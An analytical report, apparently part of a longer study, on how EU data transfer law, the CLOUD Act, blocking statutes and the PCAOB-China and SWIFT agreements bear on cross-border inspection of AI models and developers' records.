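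Member states sided with the regulators. Their negotiating position, agreed in the Council on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing definition still applied in early December 2026 because the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb. Lawmakers had split off the package's amendments to the EU AI Act, which have been in force since July 2026 and did not change the definition.

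Even if Parliament revived the Commission's wording, it would probably help recipients of model weights more than exporters, because a developer that can extract personal data from its own model would still hold personal data. If the wording is not adopted, courts can still apply *EDPS v SRB*.

### Three models and an inspector abroad

Suppose a French developer has trained a frontier model on public web text, and a government safety institute outside Europe wants the weights. The text includes many people's names, posts and contact details, which the GDPR protects even when they are public. If the model readily answers questions about named people, it would probably fail the EDPB's test, since a single recoverable phone number could be enough to fail it. The developer would then need a legal basis for the transfer, such as standard contractual clauses. This might delay the transfer, or prevent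 it if the institute could not accept the conditions. Under Hamburg's view, the developer would not need a transfer basis and could send the weights the same day.

Lawmakers could make such transfers easier. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, proposed doing so for tax authorities through a recital (an explanatory passage in the law). The recital would state that the public-interest exception in Article 49 of the GDPR covers regular exchanges of personal data under tax agreements. A comparable provision could cover AI inspections if EU or national law recognised them as in the public interest.

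A model that the French hospital has fine-tuned on its patients' records is much more likely to contain personal data. Fine-tuning often repeats a small set of records, which encourages memorisation, and even Hamburg accepts that fine-tuned models occasionally reproduce training data. A patient with a rare disease may be identifiable without a name. The GDPR also prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies, a rule that the EDPB's opinion did not address. The hospital would need both an exception for health data and a basis for the transfer, so it would probably refuse to send the weights abroad. An inspector interested in the original model might not need the hospital's version. If the hospital stores its fine-tuning as a separate file of changes, it can keep that file in France while the developer supplies the original weights.

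If a developer has published a model's weights and people around the world have copied them, the inspector can download the model from a server outside Europe. The transfer rules do not prevent this, because no European organisation has to send anything. The weights may still be personal data, and the EDPB expects regulators to consider that an unknown number of people can attack a public model by unknown methods. A European regulator could order companies under its authority to stop distributing or using the model, but the inspector would keep its copy.

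## The disputes over data transfers from Europe to the United States

The simplest legal basis for sending a French hospital's patient files to a US company is an adequacy decision, and the European Commission has issued three for the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two because US intelligence agencies had too much freedom to use Europeans' data, and the third is now under challenge. Governments that relied on one another's oversight of AI would similarly have to decide whether the other country's supervisors were good enough.

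### Early rules and Safe Harbor

Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people needed a licence from a new Data Inspection Board, and also needed the board's permission to send personal data abroad for computer processing. Without the second requirement, companies could have escaped the law by moving their records to a country with no such law.

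Other European countries soon passed similar laws, which American companies feared would become trade barriers. In 1980 the members of the OECD, including the United States, agreed on guidelines that were not legally binding. Members were to let personal data flow to one another. The main exceptions were when the receiving country did not yet substantially observe the guidelines, or when re-exporting the data would evade the sending country's law. The guidelines set up no body to decide whether a country observed them, so each government could judge for itself.

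A 1995 EU directive made that judgment a legal requirement. Companies could in principle send personal data only to countries with adequate protection. The United States had no general privacy law, so in July 2000 the Commission approved a narrower arrangement called Safe Harbor. US companies could volunteer to follow privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against those that broke their promise.

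Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish regulator in 2013. Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending its European users' data to servers in the United States, and Edward Snowden had just revealed how much electronic surveillance US agencies carried out. The regulator rejected the complaint because the Commission had approved Safe Harbor. Ireland's High Court then asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision prevented a national regulator from investigating.

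On 6 October 2015, in the judgment now called *Schrems I*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission's Safe Harbor decision did not prevent national regulators from examining complaints about data transfers, and it invalidated the decision. The court explained in *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision is invalid* (2015) that another country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Commission had never found that US law met this standard. It had examined only the scheme, which bound the companies that joined but not the US authorities. If national security requirements conflicted with the scheme's privacy principles, companies had to disregard the principles. Europeans also had no legal means of seeing, correcting or deleting the data that the authorities held.

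The court objected to what US agencies could do with the data, which no promise by Facebook could change. It did not decide whether the principles themselves were good enough.

### Privacy Shield and the second judgment

The replacement, Privacy Shield, took effect on 12 July 2016. US officials gave written assurances about the limits on surveillance, and the State Department provided an Ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints. Schrems reworded his complaint to challenge the standard contractual clauses that Facebook was now using, and the case returned to the Court of Justice.

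In *Schrems II*, on 16 July 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union invalidated Privacy Shield. This time it considered US surveillance law itself, relying on the Commission's description of that law. The court gave two main reasons in *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020). Some surveillance programmes had no stated limits and no guarantees for foreigners, so they were not confined to what was strictly necessary. Europeans also had no effective remedy, because they could not enforce their rights against US authorities in court. The Ombudsperson did not fill this gap, since the office lacked guarantees of independence and could not bind the intelligence services.

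The court upheld the standard clauses even though a contract between two companies cannot bind a foreign government. It reasoned that the clauses require companies to check the law of the destination country and to stop the transfer if they cannot keep their promises. If a company fails to stop, the regulator must suspend or prohibit the transfer.

### The transfer impact assessment

Lawyers call this check a transfer impact assessment. The EDPB set out how to do one in recommendations that it finalised in June 2021. In the hospital's case, the assessment would run as follows:

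1. The hospital lists the patient data it sends, who receives it and where the recipient may send it next.
2. It identifies its legal basis, such as standard clauses.
3. It examines whether US authorities could obtain the files in ways that go beyond what EU law accepts. It considers the written law and how the authorities apply it in practice.
4. If the protection falls short, the hospital looks for extra measures, such as encryption. If none would work, it must not send the data.
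5. It completes any formal steps that the measures require, such as seeking a regulator's approval for changes to the standard clauses.
6. It repeats the assessment at suitable intervals and watches for changes in the law.

The standard clauses the Commission issued in 2021 also require both companies to document the assessment and show it to a regulator on request. The recipient must tell the exporter about government demands for the data, if the law allows this, and must challenge any demand it has reasonable grounds to think is unlawful.

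Encryption would not help the hospital much, because a language model normally has to process a prompt in readable form. The EDPB could not think of an effective technical measure for cases where a cloud provider needs readable data and the destination country's surveillance powers go too far. The assessment is also hard for exporters to carry out. A hospital's lawyers can read a surveillance statute, but they have little chance of finding out how an intelligence agency uses it in secret, and two hospitals could reach opposite conclusions about the same supplier.

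### The Data Privacy Framework and its review court

In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limited electronic surveillance by US intelligence agencies and gave Europeans a new way to complain about it. The Attorney General then created the Data Protection Review Court by regulation. Relying on these changes, the Commission issued its third adequacy decision, for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023.

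Suppose a French patient suspects that a US agency has unlawfully collected their file. They can complain to the French data protection regulator without proving that any agency has the file. The regulator checks that the complaint is complete and has it passed to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works under the US Director of National Intelligence. The officer investigates and can order a remedy, such as deletion of the data.

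The patient then has 60 days to ask the review court to examine the officer's decision. A panel of three judges considers the classified record, helped by a special advocate who presents the patient's interests but is not the patient's lawyer. The panel's decision binds the intelligence agencies. At both stages, the patient receives the same standard reply, stating that the review either found no violation or led to a remedy. The patient never learns which, or whether an agency had the file.

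The review court is part of the US executive. *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* (Christakis, Propp and Swire, 2026) explains why US officials did not use the ordinary courts. Federal courts hear cases only from people who can show a concrete injury, and targets of secret surveillance rarely can. A court created by Congress would almost certainly have faced litigation over whether Congress could protect its judges from dismissal. The regulation instead requires the Attorney General to choose judges from outside the government for fixed terms. It also forbids day-to-day supervision of the judges and allows their removal only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity.

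### The Meta and TikTok decisions

In May 2023, almost ten years after Schrems first complained, the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion. It found that Meta's standard clauses and extra safeguards had not fixed the problems identified in *Schrems II*. The regulator had not originally proposed a fine, but the EDPB overruled it. The regulator also gave Meta five months to suspend further transfers to the United States and six months to stop unlawfully processing, including storing, the data already sent there.

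The Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework about two months later, well before either deadline. Meta could join it and continue sending data lawfully, so the suspension never took effect.

In its TikTok decision, announced on 2 May 2025, the Irish regulator treated remote access from China as a data transfer. TikTok had told the inquiry that it kept European users' data on servers outside China and that staff in China viewed it remotely. The regulator found that TikTok had not properly assessed Chinese law and so could not show that the data had protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. In its own assessment, TikTok had identified Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence that differed materially from EU standards.

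The regulator fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million for failing to inform users properly. It gave TikTok six months to comply and ordered it to suspend the transfers if it did not. Shortly before the decision, TikTok admitted that some European data had been stored on servers in China, contrary to its earlier evidence in the years-long investigation. TikTok appealed, and late in 2025 the Irish High Court put the suspension on hold while the appeal continued.

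### Whether the data stopped

Most companies never stopped transferring data between Europe and the United States. The Commission had no valid adequacy decision for the United States during two periods totaling about 45 months, but companies could use standard clauses in both.

| Framework | Time in force | Who handled Europeans' complaints about US surveillance | Gap before the next framework |
|---|---|---|---|
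| Safe Harbor | 15 years | No dedicated body | 9 months |
| Privacy Shield | 4 years | Ombudsperson at the State Department | 3 years |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | Civil Liberties Protection Officer, then the review court | |

Meta told investors in 2022 that it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe without a new framework or another legal basis for data transfers, but it kept offering both. Some companies sent data without any valid legal basis. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without one for more than two years.

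Regulators did stop some smaller transfers. In April 2021 Portugal's regulator gave the national statistics institute 12 hours to stop sending census data to the United States through a US internet company. The institute could stop using one supplier far more easily than Meta could separate its European users from the rest of Facebook.

### The Latombe case

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the third adequacy decision. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. The Commission had argued that Latombe had no right to sue, because someone who goes directly to the General Court must show that the decision concerns them individually. According to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*, the court did not decide whether he could sue and rejected his claims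 on their merits.

Latombe first argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) describes how the General Court relied on the rules for appointing and removing the review court's judges. It found it acceptable that the executive rather than Congress had created the body, because EU law requires equivalent safeguards, not identical institutions. Latombe also argued that US agencies collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or independent authority. The General Court replied that *Schrems II* did not require prior approval if adequate judicial review followed, and that the review court provided it.

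The General Court assessed US law as it stood when the Commission adopted its decision in 2023. By September 2025 the US had a new president, and critics thought he might revoke Biden's order or dismiss the judges. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, noted that the Court of Justice had previously considered the situation at the time of the legal challenge. The General Court noted, however, that the Commission must keep monitoring US law and can suspend its decision if the guarantees no longer apply.

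Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on four grounds, listed in *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). Two concern the review court's independence and its creation by the executive. A third concerns bulk collection, and the last concerns the president's power to secretly update the purposes for which bulk collection is permitted. None directly challenges the choice of 2023 as the date for judging US law, so the court could decide the appeal without considering what has happened since. The United States is a party to the proceedings. The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

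### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic commissioners at the FTC. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump claimed none of these. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that this protection was unconstitutional. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power, so the president must be able to remove its commissioners at will.

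The Commission's adequacy decision relies on the FTC to enforce companies' promises. On the day of the judgment, Schrems's organisation noyb published *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), in which it counted 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision. EU treaty law requires independent data protection authorities, and noyb argues that essentially equivalent protection must include an independent authority. It called for an "orderly" withdrawal of the adequacy decision. In a letter to the Commission, noyb (2026) added that no other US body had a broad enough enforcement role to replace the FTC.

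The EDPB raised the same concern more cautiously. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter dated 31 July, the board's chair pointed out that the Commission's decision expressly mentions the protection that the Supreme Court had just removed (Talus, 2026). The chair asked the Commission to assess the consequences but did not ask it to withdraw the decision.

Christakis and his co-authors defend the review court and leave the FTC question open. They note that both *Schrems* judgments concerned government access to data, while the FTC supervises companies and has no authority over intelligence agencies. They also give three reasons why the ruling does not allow the president to dismiss the review court's judges:

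- The Supreme Court objected to limits that Congress places on the president, whereas here the executive limited itself.
- The Supreme Court left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary.
- It also left intact earlier rulings that allow such protection for lower-ranking officers.

Critics reply that the president can revoke Biden's executive order at any time. Defenders answer that the Attorney General's regulation binds the executive while it remains in force, and that repealing it requires a public procedure with stated reasons. Both can be right, because the order and the regulation are separate documents. Either one is also worth less if the government violates it. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) reports that Trump removed the Democratic members of the relevant intelligence oversight bodies,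 and that those members say this violated the order. Their case was still before the courts in August 2026.

EU and US officials defended the framework at a conference in November 2026. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Commerce Department, saw no practical change in the FTC's role. Greenstein said that a complaint reaches the FTC only after the company, an independent complaints body and binding arbitration have failed to resolve it. Louisa Klingvall, of the European Commission, said that the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework and left other legal bases for transfers unchanged. The Commission was still assessing the matter. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework. Schrems's team was drafting a new challenge,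 but he had not yet filed it.

The critics have the stronger legal argument about the FTC. The GDPR requires the European Commission to consider whether a country has an independent regulator, and Verfassungsblog cites a case against Germany in which the Court of Justice required independence even for authorities that supervise only private companies. Greenstein describes how rarely complaints reach the FTC, but that does not answer the objection. Verfassungsblog suggests that the president could restore the FTC's independence for European data by executive order, but calls this unlikely.

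The defenders have a good case that the practical damage would be limited. If the Court of Justice annulled the decision only because of the FTC, companies could switch to standard clauses, which most EU-US transfers already use, according to Christakis and colleagues. The protections in Biden's order apply to those transfers too. If the Court of Justice instead rejected the review court, or the president revoked the order, the clauses would again face the problem that led to Meta's fine.

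### Lessons for AI oversight

The European courts judged US institutions without requiring Schrems to prove that an American agency had read his messages. If the EU accepted US safety tests of a frontier model in place of its own, a European court might similarly ask whether the testers were independent and what happened when they found a problem. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect the heads of a new AI regulator from dismissal if the regulator made and enforced rules as the FTC does. The president could promise them independence by executive order, but a successor could revoke the order.

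The United States could ask the same of Europe. American critics have long objected that EU courts judge US surveillance while the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A European demand to examine American AI systems used only for defence or national security would invite the same complaint, because the EU AI Act exempts such systems.

European pressure slowly changed US institutions. Safe Harbor had no dedicated body for complaints about surveillance. Its first successor added an Ombudsperson, and the second replaced the Ombudsperson with a review court that could issue binding decisions. US companies wanted European data, which gave their government a reason to negotiate. Agreements on AI oversight could also lapse and later be replaced. When a data transfer framework failed, companies could fall back on standard contractual clauses, but inspectors whose access depended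 on a single agreement would lose that access until governments negotiated another.

The fact that data kept flowing is a less reliable guide to whether AI services would keep running. European regulators were reluctant to interrupt services that millions of people used, and companies could appeal or wait for a new framework. The US order of June 2026 on Fable 5 came from the developer's own government, took effect at once and left no time for an appeal.

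Privacy law also protects individuals, who can go to court when their rights are violated. Schrems could bring a case because Facebook had sent his data abroad. A dangerous model might harm people who have never used it, and nobody may be able to sue before the harm occurs. Judges can tell from written rules whether an ombudsperson is independent, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it would help a person attack a power grid. Developers also replace frontier models within months, whereas Schrems's complaint took almost ten years to lead to a fine.

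In the privacy dispute, Europe also controlled the data that the American side wanted, because a European regulator could order a company in Dublin to stop sending it. In AI oversight, European authorities want models and records that are mostly in the United States, and stopping transfers out of Europe does not give them access to that evidence.

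## Demands for records held in another country

A regulator that wants records from abroad usually orders a company within its jurisdiction to retrieve them. Because no official crosses a border, the order does not openly breach the rule against enforcing law in another state. The country where the records are held may still object that the order bypasses its courts, and some countries punish companies that obey such orders.

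### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails in one Microsoft account as part of a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which it stored in Dublin. It argued that a US judge could not authorise a search in Ireland.

The magistrate ruled against Microsoft in 2014. The prosecutors had relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law, and the magistrate reasoned that a warrant under it works partly like a subpoena, an order to produce documents. The company retrieves the data itself, without police searching any premises, and a subpoena covers whatever a company controls, wherever it is. A district judge upheld the order.

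In July 2016 an appeals court unanimously ruled for Microsoft. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress says otherwise, and the 1986 law did not mention data abroad. The judges read the law as mainly protecting users' privacy, which Microsoft would invade in Dublin by collecting the emails there. Ireland had filed a brief supporting neither side. It wanted the United States to use the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks the other to gather evidence through its own courts. It offered to handle such a request quickly.

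One of the judges, Gerard Lynch, agreed with the result but thought it bad policy. Microsoft had stored the emails in Ireland because the customer claimed to live there, and it had not checked. A criminal in New York could therefore avoid a warrant by claiming to live abroad. In February 2017 a magistrate in Philadelphia ordered Google to produce emails even though it could not always tell which country they were in, because its network automatically split files and moved the pieces between countries. A model provider that routes requests around the world could have the same difficulty locating its records.

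The US Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018, but Congress changed the law in March, before the court ruled. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the new law, and in April the court dismissed the case as moot.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

The US *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires providers of communications and remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* presents this as clarifying an old principle that a company under a country's jurisdiction must produce the data it controls. US prosecutors seeking the hospital's prompts stored in Frankfurt therefore need to show only that the US cloud company controls them. If the hospital has encrypted a backup and alone holds the key,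 the company can hand over only the unreadable file, and the Act adds no duty to break the encryption.

Under the Act, prosecutors still need a warrant to obtain the contents of communications, and must show probable cause that the contents include evidence of a crime, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains. A US safety agency that only wanted to check a developer's testing could not use such a warrant. The Act also covers only what a provider holds for its customers, so it would not normally cover a developer's own test records. It might if the developer stored them with a cloud company, because the developer would then be the customer. Otherwise, an agency would need some other power over the developer.

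A provider can ask a court to cancel or change an order because it conflicts with foreign law, but the conditions are narrow. The provider has 14 days to file. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government", meaning one that has signed a data-access agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights. The court can then grant the request only if disclosure really would break that law and the interests of justice favour the provider. It weighs, among other things:

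- the interests of both governments
- the penalties the provider faces
- the customer's ties to the United States
- the importance of the data to the investigation
- whether investigators could get the data in a less harmful way

If the customer's country has no agreement, the provider cannot use this procedure. It can still ask the court to consider comity, the respect courts traditionally show for other countries' laws, because Congress left the older comity rules in place.

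The agreements also allow foreign governments to send orders directly to American providers. The Attorney General must first certify, with the Secretary of State's agreement, that the foreign country adequately protects privacy and civil liberties, and no court can review this finding. A foreign order must concern serious crime, name a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a judge or other independent authority. It may not target Americans or people in the United States. The foreign government must give the United States reciprocal access and accept periodic reviews. The U.S. Department of Justice says these agreements supplement the older treaties, which remain available for other requests.

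The first agreement, with the United Kingdom, took effect in October 2022, and one with Australia followed in January 2024. In roughly the first two years of the British agreement, British authorities sent more than 20,000 requests to American providers, while US authorities sent 63 to British ones. The imbalance reflects where the large providers are and suggests why other governments may need such agreements more than Washington does. But Britain could not use its agreement to demand every log of a frontier model for a safety review, because the demand would not be tied to a suspect or a particular crime.

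### Laws that forbid companies to comply

A blocking law forbids people or companies from giving records to a foreign authority without permission from authorities at home. China's strict laws fit this definition better than European laws, which contain several exceptions.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court judgment or administrative decision that requires a company to disclose personal data "may only be recognised or enforceable" if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty (EDPB, 2024). Because the article applies "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer", a company can sometimes disclose data without an agreement, but the foreign order alone does not justify it. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), the company needs both a legal basis for the disclosure and a ground for the transfer under Chapter V.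 The same two conditions apply when a foreign parent company receives the order and asks its European subsidiary for the data. A company that breaks the transfer rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends a similar rule to non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Providers must take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data where this would conflict with EU or national law. If no international agreement covers a foreign order that creates such a conflict, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, for example by linking it to particular suspects. A court there must also be able to review the provider's objection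 and take account of interests that EU law protects. The provider may ask a national authority for an opinion if the order might affect trade secrets or national security. If the provider may comply, it must still hand over as little data as it can.

Together, the two articles make it largely unnecessary to settle whether model weights are personal data. Article 48 applies to a foreign order for the Frankfurt copy if the model contains personal data, and Article 32 applies to the operator that holds the copy if it contains none. A French developer that keeps its weights on its own computers would fall under Article 48 but not Article 32, which covers only providers of data processing services.

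China's laws contain no such list of exceptions. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies any data stored in China without the Chinese authorities' approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets the same rule for personal information. The authorities decide on requests under treaties or on the principle of equality and mutual benefit, and neither article sets a deadline. For a breach of Article 36 with serious consequences, the authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and close its business.

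Whether either Chinese article applies depends on where the data is stored and who asks for it. Neither clearly covers a request from a foreign safety institute with no enforcement powers. Such an institute might be able to obtain a Chinese developer's test results without the approval the articles require, though China's ordinary export rules could still block the transfer.

### When two orders conflict

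Suppose prosecutors in New York suspect someone of insurance fraud and serve a warrant on the US cloud company for prompts that the French hospital stored in Frankfurt. A US judge can hold the company in contempt and fine it daily if it refuses, but a European regulator can fine it for an unlawful transfer if it complies. In 2019 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor said that a CLOUD Act warrant with no international agreement behind it would rarely give a company a lawful basis to disclose European data. The main exception they saw was an emergency in which someone's life or safety depended on the disclosure.

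US courts have usually ordered companies to produce records even when a foreign law forbids it. In the *Aérospatiale* case of 1987, two French aircraft makers argued that a French blocking law prevented them from producing documents for an American lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that such a law does not take away a US court's power to order production, and told courts to weigh the interests on both sides. Companies that cite the French law have struggled to show that they face a real risk of punishment, since the best-known conviction under it, in 2007, brought a fine of only €10,000.

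Three Chinese banks also failed to resist a US demand for records in 2019. US investigators wanted the records of a Hong Kong company that they suspected of moving money for North Korea, and the banks replied that Chinese law required the US government to ask the Chinese government for them. A federal judge held the banks in contempt and set a fine of $50,000 a day for each. The appeals court agreed, partly because China had answered few earlier requests. One of the banks had no branch in the United States, only accounts at American banks through which it moved dollars. The demand still applied to that bank because the US government could have cut off those accounts.

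A company's public promises can't remove the conflict. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said that he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. He explained that Microsoft would contest a request it thought unfounded but would have to obey a valid one. His answer is good evidence of what Microsoft thinks the law requires, but weaker evidence that no disclosure has occurred, because US courts can forbid a provider to reveal an order and an executive in Paris might not hear of it.

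Neither government has much reason to give way in a single case, so the pressure falls on the company. Two long disputes ended when governments agreed on terms of access.

### The audit papers of Chinese companies

Companies that sell shares in New York must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. In 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which show what the auditor checked and found. The board inspects audit firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years China refused to let it inspect firms there.

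The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) traces China's restrictions on American access to audit documents. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the country's stock market regulator, limited access on national security grounds. A 2013 agreement let the two sides exchange documents for investigations of suspected violations. The law firm WilmerHale's *PCAOB and China Reach Agreement on Sharing Information* notes that the agreement did not allow routine inspections. A pilot inspection programme in 2016 ended early because the PCAOB judged its access insufficient.

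Congress then set a penalty in the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign government had stopped it from fully inspecting an auditor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, had to ban trading in the securities of that auditor's clients. The PCAOB made its first finding against China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It affected 15 accounting firms with over 160 listed clients, worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*. Trading bans could have begun in 2024.

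The two governments reached an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three terms. The board alone would choose which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine. Its staff would see complete working papers and could keep information as needed. The staff could also question anyone who had worked on the audits.

The governments never published the text of the agreement, and they described it differently. The CSRC said the arrangement was reciprocal, so each side could inspect auditors in the other's territory, according to China Justice Observer's *China and U.S. Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement* (2022). The CSRC also said that Chinese officials would pass on the documents and take part in interviews. Inspectors would be able to view some sensitive material, including personal data, under "view only" procedures. The Congressional Research Service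 warned that China might use its role to slow inspections or influence which records the Americans saw.

The first inspections tested these terms. More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong from September to November 2022 (PCAOB, 2022). They chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and looked for the types of audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They started with five audits, then added two in which the firms had done part of the work for another auditor, and one more after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. They also requested two large batches of documents, one halfway through and one at the end, to see whether China would deliver them on time. China met the deadlines, and the PCAOB withdrew its finding in December.

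According to the PCAOB, Chinese officials withheld and redacted nothing. The CSRC said that it had given "proper treatment" to personal details in the papers (*China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question*, reposted by Mondo Visione, 2022). Both accounts may be accurate if inspectors read the full papers on site but left with copies that omitted some details. Outsiders cannot check this without the text of the agreement.

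The inspectors found that all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen, and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's work. The PCAOB called these rates unacceptable but similar to those from its first inspections in other countries. Eight audits, selected partly for their risk, are weak evidence about Chinese audits in general, but the findings do show that the inspectors saw enough to identify problems. In November 2023 the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

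The Taipei Times (2023) reported a second round of inspections in Hong Kong that covered about a dozen companies, including the ride-hailing company Didi. By then Congress had shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was "gaming" the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

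In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). He was the first head of the board to visit mainland China, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). American inspectors, who had been confined to Hong Kong in 2022, were now working on the mainland, but the agreement still depended on their getting access each year.

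### The SWIFT bank-transfer records

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks worldwide. A message typically names the sender, the recipient, their banks and the amount. For safety, SWIFT used to keep identical copies of its messages in the Netherlands and in Virginia.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to subpoena the copies of records that SWIFT kept in Virginia, to trace terrorists' money. The Treasury did not need a judge's approval, and it kept the programme secret. SWIFT complied but negotiated some limits. Treasury analysts could search the data only in terrorism cases, and SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and stop them.

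The *New York Times* revealed the programme in June 2006. In September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law, even though the company had to obey the subpoenas in the United States. The Treasury promised to limit its use of the data, and the EU appointed a French judge, Jean-Louis Bruguière, to check that it did.

SWIFT then opened a data centre in Switzerland, and from the beginning of 2010 it no longer kept copies in the United States of messages sent within Europe. The United States negotiated with the EU, though the Treasury might instead have tried to make SWIFT's American operation fetch the records, as prosecutors tried with Microsoft. The European Parliament rejected an interim agreement in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, mainly because members thought it protected privacy too weakly. It approved a revised agreement in July, which took effect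 on 1 August.

Under the 2010 agreement, a request goes through these steps:

1. The Treasury asks SWIFT for categories of messages, explains why it needs them and makes the request as narrow as it can. It may not ask for messages in the EU's single euro payments system.
2. It sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that the request meets these conditions.
3. If Europol approves, the request becomes binding on SWIFT in the EU as well as the United States, and SWIFT sends the messages to the Treasury.
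4. Treasury analysts may search the messages only if they already have evidence that a person is linked to terrorism. They may not look through the whole collection for suspicious patterns.
5. Overseers check the searches. One of them is a person whom the European Commission appoints and the United States clears to see secret material. They can ask for more evidence and can block a search.
6. The Treasury deletes messages that no search has extracted after five years.

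Europol's check was weak at first. Its data protection supervisors inspected the process in late 2010 and found the Treasury's written requests too vague to judge. Europol had nevertheless approved them all, partly on information it received orally. The requests also cover many innocent people, because SWIFT cannot pick out one suspect's messages and sends whole categories instead.

The overseers in Washington had more detailed evidence because they could look at each search and the reasons for it. They have queried searches and blocked some. But they could see only what happened inside this programme. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had been getting SWIFT's data by other means. The European Parliament voted in favour of suspending the agreement, but the European Commission asked Washington for explanations, found no breach and left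 the agreement in force.

### Terms for inspecting an AI developer

The two settlements differ most in who held the records and what could happen if access failed.

| Term | Chinese audit papers, from 2022 | SWIFT messages, from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the records | The US inspectors alone, by their account | The US Treasury, with Europol's approval |
| Where officials read them | At first in Hong Kong, later also in Shanghai | At the US Treasury |
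| Who watched | Chinese officials, who passed on papers and joined interviews | Overseers for the EU and SWIFT, who could block searches |
| What inspectors kept | Copies as needed, with special treatment of personal data | All the messages, for up to five years unless a search extracted them |
| Sanction behind the request | A ban on trading the companies' shares in the United States | A legally binding order on SWIFT; either government could suspend the agreement |

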